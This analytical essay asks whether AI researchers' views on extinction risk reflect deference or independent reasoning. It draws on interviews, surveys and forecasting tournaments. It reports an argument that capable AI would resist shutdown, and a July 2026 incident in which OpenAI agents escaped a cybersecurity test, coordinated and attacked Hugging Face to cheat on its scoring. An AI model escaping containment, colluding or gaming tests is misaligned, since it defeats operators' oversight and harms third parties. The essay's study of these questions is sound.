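Interviews can show what people know better than a list of terms can. In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then at Stanford University, spoke to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences, and the invitation did not mention risk. Gates presented the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates also presented the argument that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off.

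About three-quarters of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They split fairly evenly on whether each argument was valid. Those who rejected the arguments said, among other things, that developers would test systems before releasing them, that nobody would design a system with such incentives, that humans or other AIs would oversee it, or that ordinary progress would solve the problem. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI, and 11 about other large threats to humanity.

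The interviewees gave these reasons on the spot, so simple deference to LeCun or Ng can't fully explain their views. But people will give reasons when asked, even if they reached their view in another way. Some interviewees also changed their answers. Of the thirty who said at some point that general AI would never happen, nine went on to estimate when it might. Most of the interviewees hadn't thought about what AI would be like in fifty years, so many of their answers were probably first impressions.

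Gates reports in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that researchers who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were slightly more likely to find the arguments valid. Field's survey found the same weak pattern, and the same two explanations apply. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Field drew the nine statements from objections in 42 of the interviews.

### Do researchers take reassurance from their colleagues?

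A newcomer to a field can learn something from the fact that nobody there is worried, but how much depends on how many of them have studied the arguments. Suppose that a researcher who has studied them would speak up half the time if the danger were real, and one time in ten if it weren't. The silence of ten such researchers reduces the odds of danger by a factor of more than 350. The silence of ten researchers who have never studied the arguments doesn't change the odds, but an outsider can't tell the two groups apart by their silence.

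Some of the interviewees seem to have mistakenly deferred, in a sense, to people they thought were handling the risk, rather than to skeptics who deny it. According to the analysis of the interviews, many researchers thought that others were "on top of this", meaning that society, the leading companies or governments had safeguards in place or would introduce them. Similarly, everyone in a crowd at an accident may assume that somebody else has called an ambulance.

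Researchers can be reassured by their colleagues' calm only if they believe their colleagues are calm. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether they do. It surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of about thirty statements, then guessed what share of the field would agree. If dismissers are conforming to an imaginary consensus, respondents should have overestimated how skeptical the field is.

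| Statement | Share who agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding general AI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward general AI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly transform society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
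| Scaling up existing methods will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |

Researchers' average guesses about their colleagues' views on the priority of general AI and on catastrophe were within two percentage points of the actual figures. On average, they correctly estimated that more than a third of the field thought an AI catastrophe plausible. This is fairly strong evidence against pluralistic ignorance about the risk. They underestimated by 16 points how many colleagues expected AI to transform society, but that statement covers benefits as well as dangers.

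The average guess can be right even if most individual guesses are wrong. Across all the statements, respondents' guesses were typically off by about 20 points. Some dismissers may well have thought that nearly everyone agreed with them, but the published averages would not show this because they combine dismissers' guesses with everyone else's. We would also expect guesses near 50% from people who had no idea, so the accurate figure of 56% is less impressive than the accurate figure of 37%.

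The last row may matter most for the dismissers. Respondents thought the field was almost evenly divided on whether scaling up existing methods would be enough, yet 83% of those who took a side rejected the claim. People copying a perceived majority would not have agreed so heavily on a question they thought was evenly split. Most of these researchers therefore seem to have independently doubted that current methods are sufficient, which is one of the main technical reasons for dismissing the risk. However, this was a view about NLP in 2022, and someone can doubt scaling and still fear what a later method will produce.

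Michael and colleagues had 327 respondents in their target group, about 5% of the researchers who qualified. People in the United States were over-represented, and more than a third of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter, where researchers who post a lot are unusually visible. The survey probably understates the number of people with serious concerns, because some objected that nuclear war was too strong a comparison and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. We can also infer little from the word "plausible" about what probability anyone had in mind. The survey covered only NLP researchers, who are one part of the field. Even so, this is the only one of these studies that compares researchers' views with what they think their colleagues believe.

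### How easily do their views change?

People in a cascade should change their minds after a little contrary evidence, although in laboratory experiments they need more. Field tested this by giving each respondent one of four short texts at random and asking them to rate the same nine statements before and after reading it. Three texts warned about powerful technology: an excerpt from Russell, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid forecast of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The fourth, a news article that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction, served as a baseline.

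Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing. Their answers shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. Field takes this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust.

The experiment was too small to show this. Only 87 of the 111 respondents continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. Comparing the final answers of two groups that size would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but people who rate the same statement twice within 15 minutes may repeat their first answer to seem consistent. The 24 who stopped may also have been the most irritated by the subject. Because the texts differed in both author and argument, a larger effect for Russell's excerpt would not have shown whether his reasons or his reputation changed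 people's answers.

The interviews suggest the opposite. Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers five to six months later, and 82 replied. Of the interviewees, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. An hour's conversation with someone who can answer objections is likely to affect beliefs more than five minutes of reading.

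But the interviews had no comparison group, the interviewer had argued that AI risk was worth worrying about, and researchers could answer yes to "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?" whether they had changed their minds or only found something new to read. Gates also found that a researcher's sympathy with the arguments did not predict whether the interview would have a lasting effect. If those who rejected the arguments had held a well-informed consensus, the interviews should have affected them less than the others. They seem to have been about as easy to influence as everyone else, which fits the idea that many of them were thinking about the question for the first time.

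### Whom do dismissers follow?

Nobody appears to have measured whether researchers who dismiss AI risk defer to prominent skeptics. Clarke asked believers on two forums whom they deferred to about timelines, but there seems to be no equivalent survey of dismissers. Neither Field nor Michael and colleagues asked respondents whose judgment they relied on. The claim that dismissers take their view from LeCun or Ng therefore rests on the two men's prominence, which does not establish that they influenced anyone. Judging by fame alone, we would probably have expected Yudkowsky to top Clarke's list of people believers deferred to, but Cotra was well ahead of him.

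Some indirect evidence suggests that dismissal of AI risk does not start with the most eminent researchers. Among the interviewees, people who rejected the two arguments had a lower average h-index, a measure of how often a researcher's papers are cited. People at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people). On this evidence, if junior researchers were copying the most eminent people in their field, they would be copying people who took the risk more seriously than they did.

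Gates describes the analysis as messy and did not correct the correlation for multiple comparisons. An unusually famous skeptic could also have a large following without being typical of eminent researchers. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that dismissal spreads through prestige.

The famous skeptics probably inherited their field's attitude to AI risk as much as they shaped it. Krueger dates the profession's indifference to the years before 2012, when Ng had not yet made his remark about Mars. Doubts about thinking machines are much older, and in 1950 Turing published replies to nine objections to the idea that a machine could think, one of which was that the consequences would be too dreadful. Yudkowsky likewise inherited a fear that Turing had expressed before him. This history is weak evidence about the present, because someone entering the field today could still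 pick up the attitude from LeCun.

Citation analysis would be harder to apply to dismissers than to others in the dispute, because skeptics have made much of their case in newsletters, interviews and opinion pieces, where people seldom give references. A study like Greenberg's would have to trace repeated arguments and phrases instead, such as the comparison with Mars or the list of past panics. For example, in his letter, Ng credits Andreessen with the argument about panics but disagrees with him about jobs, so he seems to have weighed Andreessen's essay and accepted part of it.

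Groups that formed their views independently are no easier to find among dismissers than among believers. In Field's survey, academics and people in industry gave similar average answers when asked whether people overstate the risks (3.27 and 3.57 out of 5). Because the two groups have different incentives, this is slight evidence against the suggestion that companies' interests explain the skepticism. But researchers in both groups attend the same conferences and often trained in the same departments, so they could have picked up the same attitude there.

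When a prominent skeptic changes sides, outsiders can more easily see who was deferring to whom. Several have done so, including Bengio, who has said that he used to dismiss the danger.

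## When well-known researchers changed their minds, did others follow?

Hinton and Bengio both said publicly in the spring of 2023 that advanced AI had begun to frighten them. In cascade theory, people change their minds when those they copy do. If machine learning researchers had been calm because their most eminent colleagues were calm, many of them should have become more worried that year. AI Impacts surveyed the field in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, so we can check whether they did.

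### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds?

Hinton had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the human brain, according to MIT Sloan. In 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views and now expected machines to become much more intelligent than people (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He had seen a Google language model explain why jokes were funny. He also reasoned that such models already knew far more than any one person with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain, so their way of learning might be better than the brain's. In March he told an interviewer that AI wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable" and declined to say more, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. He left Google in May to speak freely about the dangers, TIME reports. People who wanted to follow him that spring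 knew which way his views had moved, but he had given no probability they could adopt.

Bengio gave a much fuller account in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He writes that he read Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* before it came out and understood its argument about losing control of AI. He set the worry aside because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his own laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening. He also thought future systems would probably be so different from existing ones that it was hard to design safeguards for them, and he expected society to gain a great deal from AI long before any danger arose.

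When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed by its command of language. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its makers had probably changed little besides using more computing power and data. This counted against his own papers, which had argued that deliberate reasoning needed ingredients that existing methods lacked. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He also read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

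Bengio's earlier view doesn't look like the product of a cascade. He had read one of the best cases for concern but didn't think the problem was urgent, because he believed human-level AI was far off. Evidence could contradict that belief, and he changed his mind when the evidence changed. He also describes a less creditable influence. Accepting the danger meant questioning the value of his life's work, and he recalls "somehow looking the other way." The same discomfort could affect thousands of AI researchers at once without any of them copying another. He is describing this in retrospect, though, and people who have changed their minds may make their old view sound more careless than it was.

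He was not entirely independent of Hinton either. He credits a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023 with explaining why human-level AI would soon become superhuman, since computers can share what they have learned far faster than people can by speaking. But he had already signed the March 2023 open letter urging caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. Hinton also gave him an argument he could check, not just an opinion.

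LeCun, their fellow Turing Award winner, saw the same chatbots and still dismissed the risk, so the new systems did not force everyone to the same conclusion. His disagreement also makes the comparison between the two surveys harder to interpret, because researchers looking to the three laureates for a lead could now follow either side.

Even so, pure deference would predict a large shift. Suppose someone starts at even odds of serious danger, relies entirely on the three laureates, and treats each as an independent signal that is right 70% of the time. When all three seem unworried, that person puts the chance of danger at about 7%. When two are alarmed and one is not, the chance is 70%.

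### Did researchers' estimates move?

AI Impacts stopped collecting answers for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* on August 3, 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT appeared. Grace and colleagues ran the next round five months after Hinton left Google.

| Question | Summer 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | median 5%, mean 15.7% | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
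| Chance that inability to control AI causes it | median 10%, mean 20.5% | median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Share giving an "extremely bad" long-run outcome at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
| Share wanting society to prioritize AI safety research more | 69% | 70% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of outdoing people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |

The median answers to the two extinction questions did not change, and the means, which are less distorted by round-number answers, hardly changed either. A rough calculation that pools the two questions and uses the published spread of answers suggests that the average estimate is unlikely to have risen by more than about three percentage points. If a typical follower of Hinton or Bengio raised their estimate by 20 points, then probably no more than about one researcher in seven followed them.

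Concern fell on the question about long-run outcomes. The drop from 48% to 38% is too large to be chance in samples of about 560 and 2,700 people, though 2022 may have been the unusual year. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9% in 2016, 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. AI Impacts invited authors from six venues in 2023 and only two in 2022, but respondents from the original two gave answers much like everyone else's.

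The 2023 round also contained a more direct sign that Hinton and Bengio had not won over their colleagues. Of 671 researchers who answered a question about why people worry about future AI risks, 55% blamed misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". They may have been thinking of the general public, since both men clearly understand the subject.

This is fairly good evidence that most researchers were not simply copying their field's most eminent people on extinction risk. It is weaker evidence that their views were well informed, since real cascades can be hard to break and someone who had never thought much about extinction might give 5% in both years out of habit. Researchers may also have been following somebody else, such as LeCun or a respected colleague.

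### Can new evidence be separated from new leaders?

ChatGPT, GPT-4, two widely publicized open letters and Hinton's resignation all came between the two surveys. If extinction estimates had doubled, we could not have told whether researchers were responding to the chatbots or to Hinton. Bengio changed his mind because of the chatbots, so his announcement was partly a response to evidence that everyone else could see.

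A small change is easier to interpret, because neither the chatbots nor the famous converts can have had a large effect unless they pushed in opposite directions. For example, one researcher might have been reassured that ChatGPT mostly did what people asked, while Hinton's warning frightened another. If many people had moved apart in this way, the answers would probably have become more spread out, but their standard deviation was nearly the same in both rounds (22 and 23 points on the general question).

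The expected date of human-level AI came 13 years closer, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. It is hard to tell how much of this shift was due to ChatGPT and how much to Hinton and Bengio, who had both announced that they expected powerful AI sooner. But both men had also argued that its earlier arrival made it more dangerous, and their colleagues' views on the danger hardly changed. People who copied the two men's conclusions would have changed their minds about both the date and the danger, whereas people who were impressed by ChatGPT and already had their own view about the danger might well have changed only the date.

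According to Portfolio's figures, the median answer to the general extinction question had doubled by December 2024, but the mean had risen by only about two points. Nobody as prominent had changed sides in the meantime, though Hinton had won the Nobel Prize in Physics two months before the survey and used the occasion to repeat his warning. AI systems had also improved a great deal. Hinton's warning or the improvement in AI could have raised the answers, but the mean rose so little that there isn't much to explain.

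### Do believers move when their forecasters do?

For believers, the most useful cases are forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, because their most trusted forecasters have publicly changed their dates. In August 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) from about 2050 to about 2040. Her reasons included faster progress than she had expected and a lower bar for what would count as transformative. Two months later she topped the list of people Clarke's respondents deferred to.

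If Cotra's followers moved because she did, their dates should have shifted soon after her post, and by more than the dates of people who did not follow her. Clarke's survey collected names but not dates, and nobody appears to have tracked the same believers through that summer. The published researchers surveyed by AI Impacts are a rough comparison group. AI Impacts finished its 2022 round within days of her post, and the researchers' date came forward by 13 years in 14 months. Most of them had probably never read Cotra, so a shift that large suggests that many of her readers would have moved without her, though the questions were not the same. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had also brought their dates for general AI forward that spring, after new results from Google and DeepMind and before she published.

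Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts should provide a better test, because his dates have moved in both directions. In April 2025 he and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. Later that year he moved his own median to around 2030, and in spring 2026 he moved it earlier again as measured progress on long software tasks sped up. If others were following him, their forecasts should have moved later and then earlier too. Again, nobody seems to have measured whether they did. The effect would be hard to detect because his forecasts were very uncertain. One published set gave a 10% chance by 2027 and did not reach 90% until 2195, so a follower might not notice a change of two or three years in his median.

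Cotra and Kokotajlo explain their revisions at length and tie them to public results. This is good practice, but it makes it hard to tell whether readers who revised their views with them were deferring to them or were persuaded by the results. The cleanest test would be a respected forecaster who changed a predicted date and refused to say why.

Some evidence from outside the believers' forums suggests that experts don't take their forecasts from the most outspoken people. Portfolio cites the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

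### Did opinion follow events or names in 2026?

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to pace AI development. The letter contains no estimate of the risk of extinction, whereas the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explicitly mentions extinction. An employee could sign the July letter out of concern about cyberattacks, or because they think it prudent to have a way to slow down even if nobody ever uses it. Counting all the signers as believers would therefore be a mistake. We also can't tell from a signature whether the signer had changed their mind.

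Also in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania, investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and cheat on it. This was new evidence about AI risk because AI systems had acted together against their operators' intentions outside a laboratory exercise.

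Well-known people warned about AI risk in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). Within days, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic backed him in words close to Coxon's and put the risk at more than 10%. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes that week as a new high in public anxiety about AI. Paul Christiano, whom some of Clarke's respondents had named in 2022, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

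Coxon's resignation seems to have changed what people were willing to say more than what they believed, though the run of agreement that followed looks like a cascade. Hubinger already led Anthropic's alignment work, and Christiano had worked on the problem for years. According to International Business Times, Coxon claimed that he heard executives express fear in private while they chose sensible-sounding phrases for the press. If he was right, his resignation led some people to speak more openly but added little to the evidence.

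Numerical estimates can spread in the same way. Hinton told the BBC in the same week that a 10% chance did not seem unreasonable. That nearly matched the estimate Hubinger had just published, and Hinton's phrasing suggests he was reacting to a number someone had put to him. Counting the two as separate estimates would probably mean counting Hubinger's twice.

The effect on ordinary researchers is harder to measure. The newest AI Impacts results date from December 2024, which is too early to show it. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represented researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. Cybernews polled 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, after both the attack and the September warnings.

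The poll hints at a change. Sandle reports a majority for slowing or stopping, while only about a third of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress in 2023 and 2024. Chance alone would not usually produce a gap of more than 15 points, even with so few respondents. The questions differed, though, since AI Impacts asked which pace would make people most optimistic. Cybernews also had no earlier round for comparison, and people who answer a news site's poll may differ from those who answer AI Impacts' surveys.

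If opinion did move, the other answers suggest that events influenced it more than well-known researchers did. Playtech reports that 48.5% of the same researchers still expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity, and only 9.7% expected an extremely negative one. Most saw the main dangers in how people would use AI and in its effects on society. Researchers who had taken their view from Hubinger or Hinton that autumn would more likely have named extinction as the main danger. Wanting to slow down while staying hopeful about the long run is a natural response to a summer in which a company lost control of its own test.

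## What happened when the two groups studied each other's arguments and made forecasts?

If people disagree only because each side has copied its own early members, sharing reasons should shrink the disagreement. In the binary model, two queues of people facing the same question can settle on opposite answers, one on High because its first two members adopted and the other on Low because its first two rejected. If the queues met and everyone showed their private signals, they would all arrive at the same estimate, which would be much better than either queue's earlier one. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has twice brought worried and unworried people together to try something similar.

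### A tournament that paid people to persuade each other

In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. About half were superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events up to two years ahead. The rest were experts, including AI researchers and think-tank staff who study extinction. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes four stages of deliberation, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Because no one could be rewarded after human extinction, most of the money rewarded other things, such as persuading people or guessing their answers, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

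The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 3% chance that it would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, which the tournament counted as extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts and superforecasters were further apart on AI, in percentage points, than on any other threat, and that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. When the institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, they mostly kept their answers.

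The debate was less thorough than its length suggests. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, complained that it was spread over 59 questions, and he noticed no expert with substantial knowledge of machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look at it closely. Another participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten the question. A different commenter gave dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The tournament is therefore weak evidence about what happens when people really share their reasons.

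Participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. Someone who had only copied an alarming opinion about AI would have no reason to worry more about nuclear war. A general sense that the world is fragile would explain the pattern, but so would belonging to a community that worries about all these threats. According to a commenter who quoted the institute's report, about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

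*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range AI risk forecasts. People who talk mostly to others who share their worry would be likely to make this mistake. If they also treat agreement as evidence, they will be overconfident.

### Eight weeks of argument between chosen opponents

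The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and more time for each. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. The project had 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1% in the 2022 tournament, and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to cooperate. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the institute expected each to put the risk above 10%. It found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through a wider search.

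Before the discussions began, the institute asked the skeptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy on why this may be the most important century in history. Most of them also attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Everyone argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

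The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this strictly, as either human extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below a million people, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. A world ruled by AI in which billions of people still lived and traded would not count, though it would count as disempowerment in the AI Impacts survey.

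| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest answer | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest answer | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI risk in the weeks after GPT-4 came out. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had shifted some probability from extinction to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. The small convergence therefore came at least as much from the news as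 from the debate.

The strict definition doesn't explain the gap. When the institute asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median skeptic put the chance at 1% and the median concerned participant put it at 32%.

### Why did they still disagree?

One of the four explanations Rosenberg and colleagues considered was that the participants had not engaged enough or did not understand each other. They found moderate evidence against it. At the end, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. For the skeptical side, both groups' answers included the difficulty of killing everybody, the number of things that would have to go wrong before 2100 and the lack of real examples behind the theory. The skeptics correctly reported that the concerned participants feared fast progress, unsolved problems in controlling AI, instrumental convergence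 and commercial pressure to be careless.

The match was imperfect. The skeptics' summary left out the concerned participants' argument that survival would require many things to go right, which reverses the skeptics' own argument about the number of steps. The skeptics also attributed the argument that people should prepare for the worst even if it is unlikely to the concerned participants much more often than those participants made it themselves. The researchers judged the similarity themselves, without the blind judges that an ideological Turing test would use, and some participants still thought the other side misunderstood them. Even so, people on both sides could clearly explain why others disagreed with them.

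Another explanation was that the camps expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should agree on what each event would mean and differ only on how likely it was. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe, and the institute collected forecasts on the best of them. The table gives each group's median answers to five.

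| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned / skeptics | Concerned group's estimate of catastrophe if it does / doesn't | Skeptics' estimate of catastrophe if it does / doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Leading alignment researchers change their minds | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
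| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Technologies that could cause extinction advance | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

The question expected to bring the camps closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself. Most skeptics were unmoved by theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would raise their estimates. If no such ability had appeared by 2030, the concerned participants would be somewhat reassured. Yet learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of skeptic and concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

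Even this question may be hard to settle. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute summary asked whether "avoiding shutdown" meant renting servers from several companies, so that one copy could replace another, or breaking into secure computing clusters, which is much harder. OpenAI agents broke out of a test in July 2026, but that alone would not settle the question, which also requires an AI to copy itself and acquire resources.

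The answers to some popular questions, such as whether AI will speed up American economic growth before 2030 or write academic articles and successful apps, would not have changed the median person's estimate in either camp. Skeptics also had little reason to expect that their estimates would rise much, since somebody who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising it to 1%. So events before 2030 explained little of the disagreement.

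The evidence better supported the explanation that the camps had different expectations about the longer term. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that AI would outdo people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction or another severe outcome, such as halving the population or making most people miserable. The camps disagreed much less about whether AI will eventually go badly than about whether it will do so this century.

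Many of these skeptics were not dismissers as the term is used here. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another objected to being called a skeptic because he was concerned about AI. People who dismiss AI risk would probably not have spent 80 hours on the project.

The last explanation was that the camps see the world differently in ways that go beyond AI, and the project often traced disputes to such differences. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The concerned were also more willing to trust an argument with many logical steps.

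### Whose change of mind would move them?

For the median skeptic, the most informative question of all was whether superforecasters would change their minds about AI risk. It was about 20 times as informative as the next best question, by the measure Rosenberg and colleagues used. For the median concerned participant, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether highly respected alignment researchers would change their minds. The estimates imply that the questions were about superforecasters becoming more worried and alignment researchers becoming less worried.

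Each group would have been influenced mainly by its own side. A change of mind among alignment researchers would not have moved the median skeptic at all. The concerned participants would have given some weight to a change of mind among superforecasters, but found it only about a twentieth as informative as one among alignment researchers.

The Forecasting Research Institute suggests two reasons why peers matter so much. People may want to conform to their friends and colleagues, or they may infer that something surprising must have happened if people they trust have changed their minds. The institute thinks the second is more likely. It is a better reason to change one's mind than conformity, but it is also how Carol reasons in the binary model when she infers Ann's evidence from Ann's choice. The inference is sound as long as some of the peers are looking at the evidence themselves. If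 all of them are waiting to see what the others do, a few people could move the whole group.

The 11 people on each side were predicting their own behaviour, and they may not know how they would react. The question also didn't specify whether the peers would explain themselves. Participants probably assumed that a large shift among experts would come with public reasons. If so, their answers are weaker evidence of deference than they seem.

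### What does the lasting disagreement rule out?

The project is evidence against a pure cascade among its 22 participants, because they could give reasons for their views and state the other side's objections. Many followers in a cascade could not do this. Their holding firm does not count against a cascade, because people in laboratory cascades are stubborn too.

If the two camps had started from the same assumptions and differed only in their evidence, pooling that evidence should have closed the gap. At the outset, the median concerned participant put the odds of catastrophe at about 1 to 3 and the median skeptic put them at about 1 to 999, a ratio of 333. In the binary model, a gap that large requires the concerned participant to have seen about seven more signals pointing to catastrophe than the skeptic, each right 70% of the time. Eight weeks later the ratio was 208, which still requires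 a difference of more than six signals. It seems unlikely that the concerned participants still had six pieces of evidence that the skeptics had not heard.

Different starting assumptions would explain this better. Two people can agree on all the evidence and still disagree widely about the risk if one starts by assuming that less intelligent species normally go extinct and the other that humanity nearly always gets through its crises. But the study doesn't show where the participants got these assumptions. A person could pick up a sense of how the world works from admired colleagues just as easily as an opinion about AI, and then reason from it independently for years.

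How the participants were chosen would also explain much of the stability in their views. The skeptics had already spent months in the 2022 tournament, where people were paid to persuade them, and had still given answers below 1%. Anyone the tournament had persuaded would not have qualified as a skeptic. The institute chose the concerned participants for presenting their side well, which favours people who had already heard many arguments and kept their views. People who have already heard and rejected the opposing case would be unlikely to change their minds on hearing it again.

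A less flattering explanation is that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think. Karger and colleagues think this fits the tournament better than the idea that participants weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners would. Strong proponents of AI risk gave extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, when they could expect someone to check them. Participants in similar projects often keep their beliefs too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had taken part in such collaborations. Only about a third reported that the collaboration had changed beliefs, about a quarter reported no change, and the rest described it as complicated.

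We therefore can't infer what would happen if ordinary members of each group studied the other side's case for 80 hours. Many of them have probably thought about the risk much less than the participants had, and might change their minds more. About half of the machine learning researchers Gates interviewed said that one conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, though Field found almost no shift after a few minutes' reading. The adversarial collaboration included no group of people who had never formed a view. Only two of its skeptics were experts in any field the tournament covered, so we can learn little from it about machine learning researchers who dismiss the risk.

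### Who predicted AI's progress better?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. Four of these were about AI tests, and AI did better on each than most forecasters had expected.

| What happened | Probability experts had given it | Probability superforecasters had given it |
|---|---|---|
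| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' median forecast for the Olympiad medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four, so the true ratio is probably closer to that from any single result, which is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

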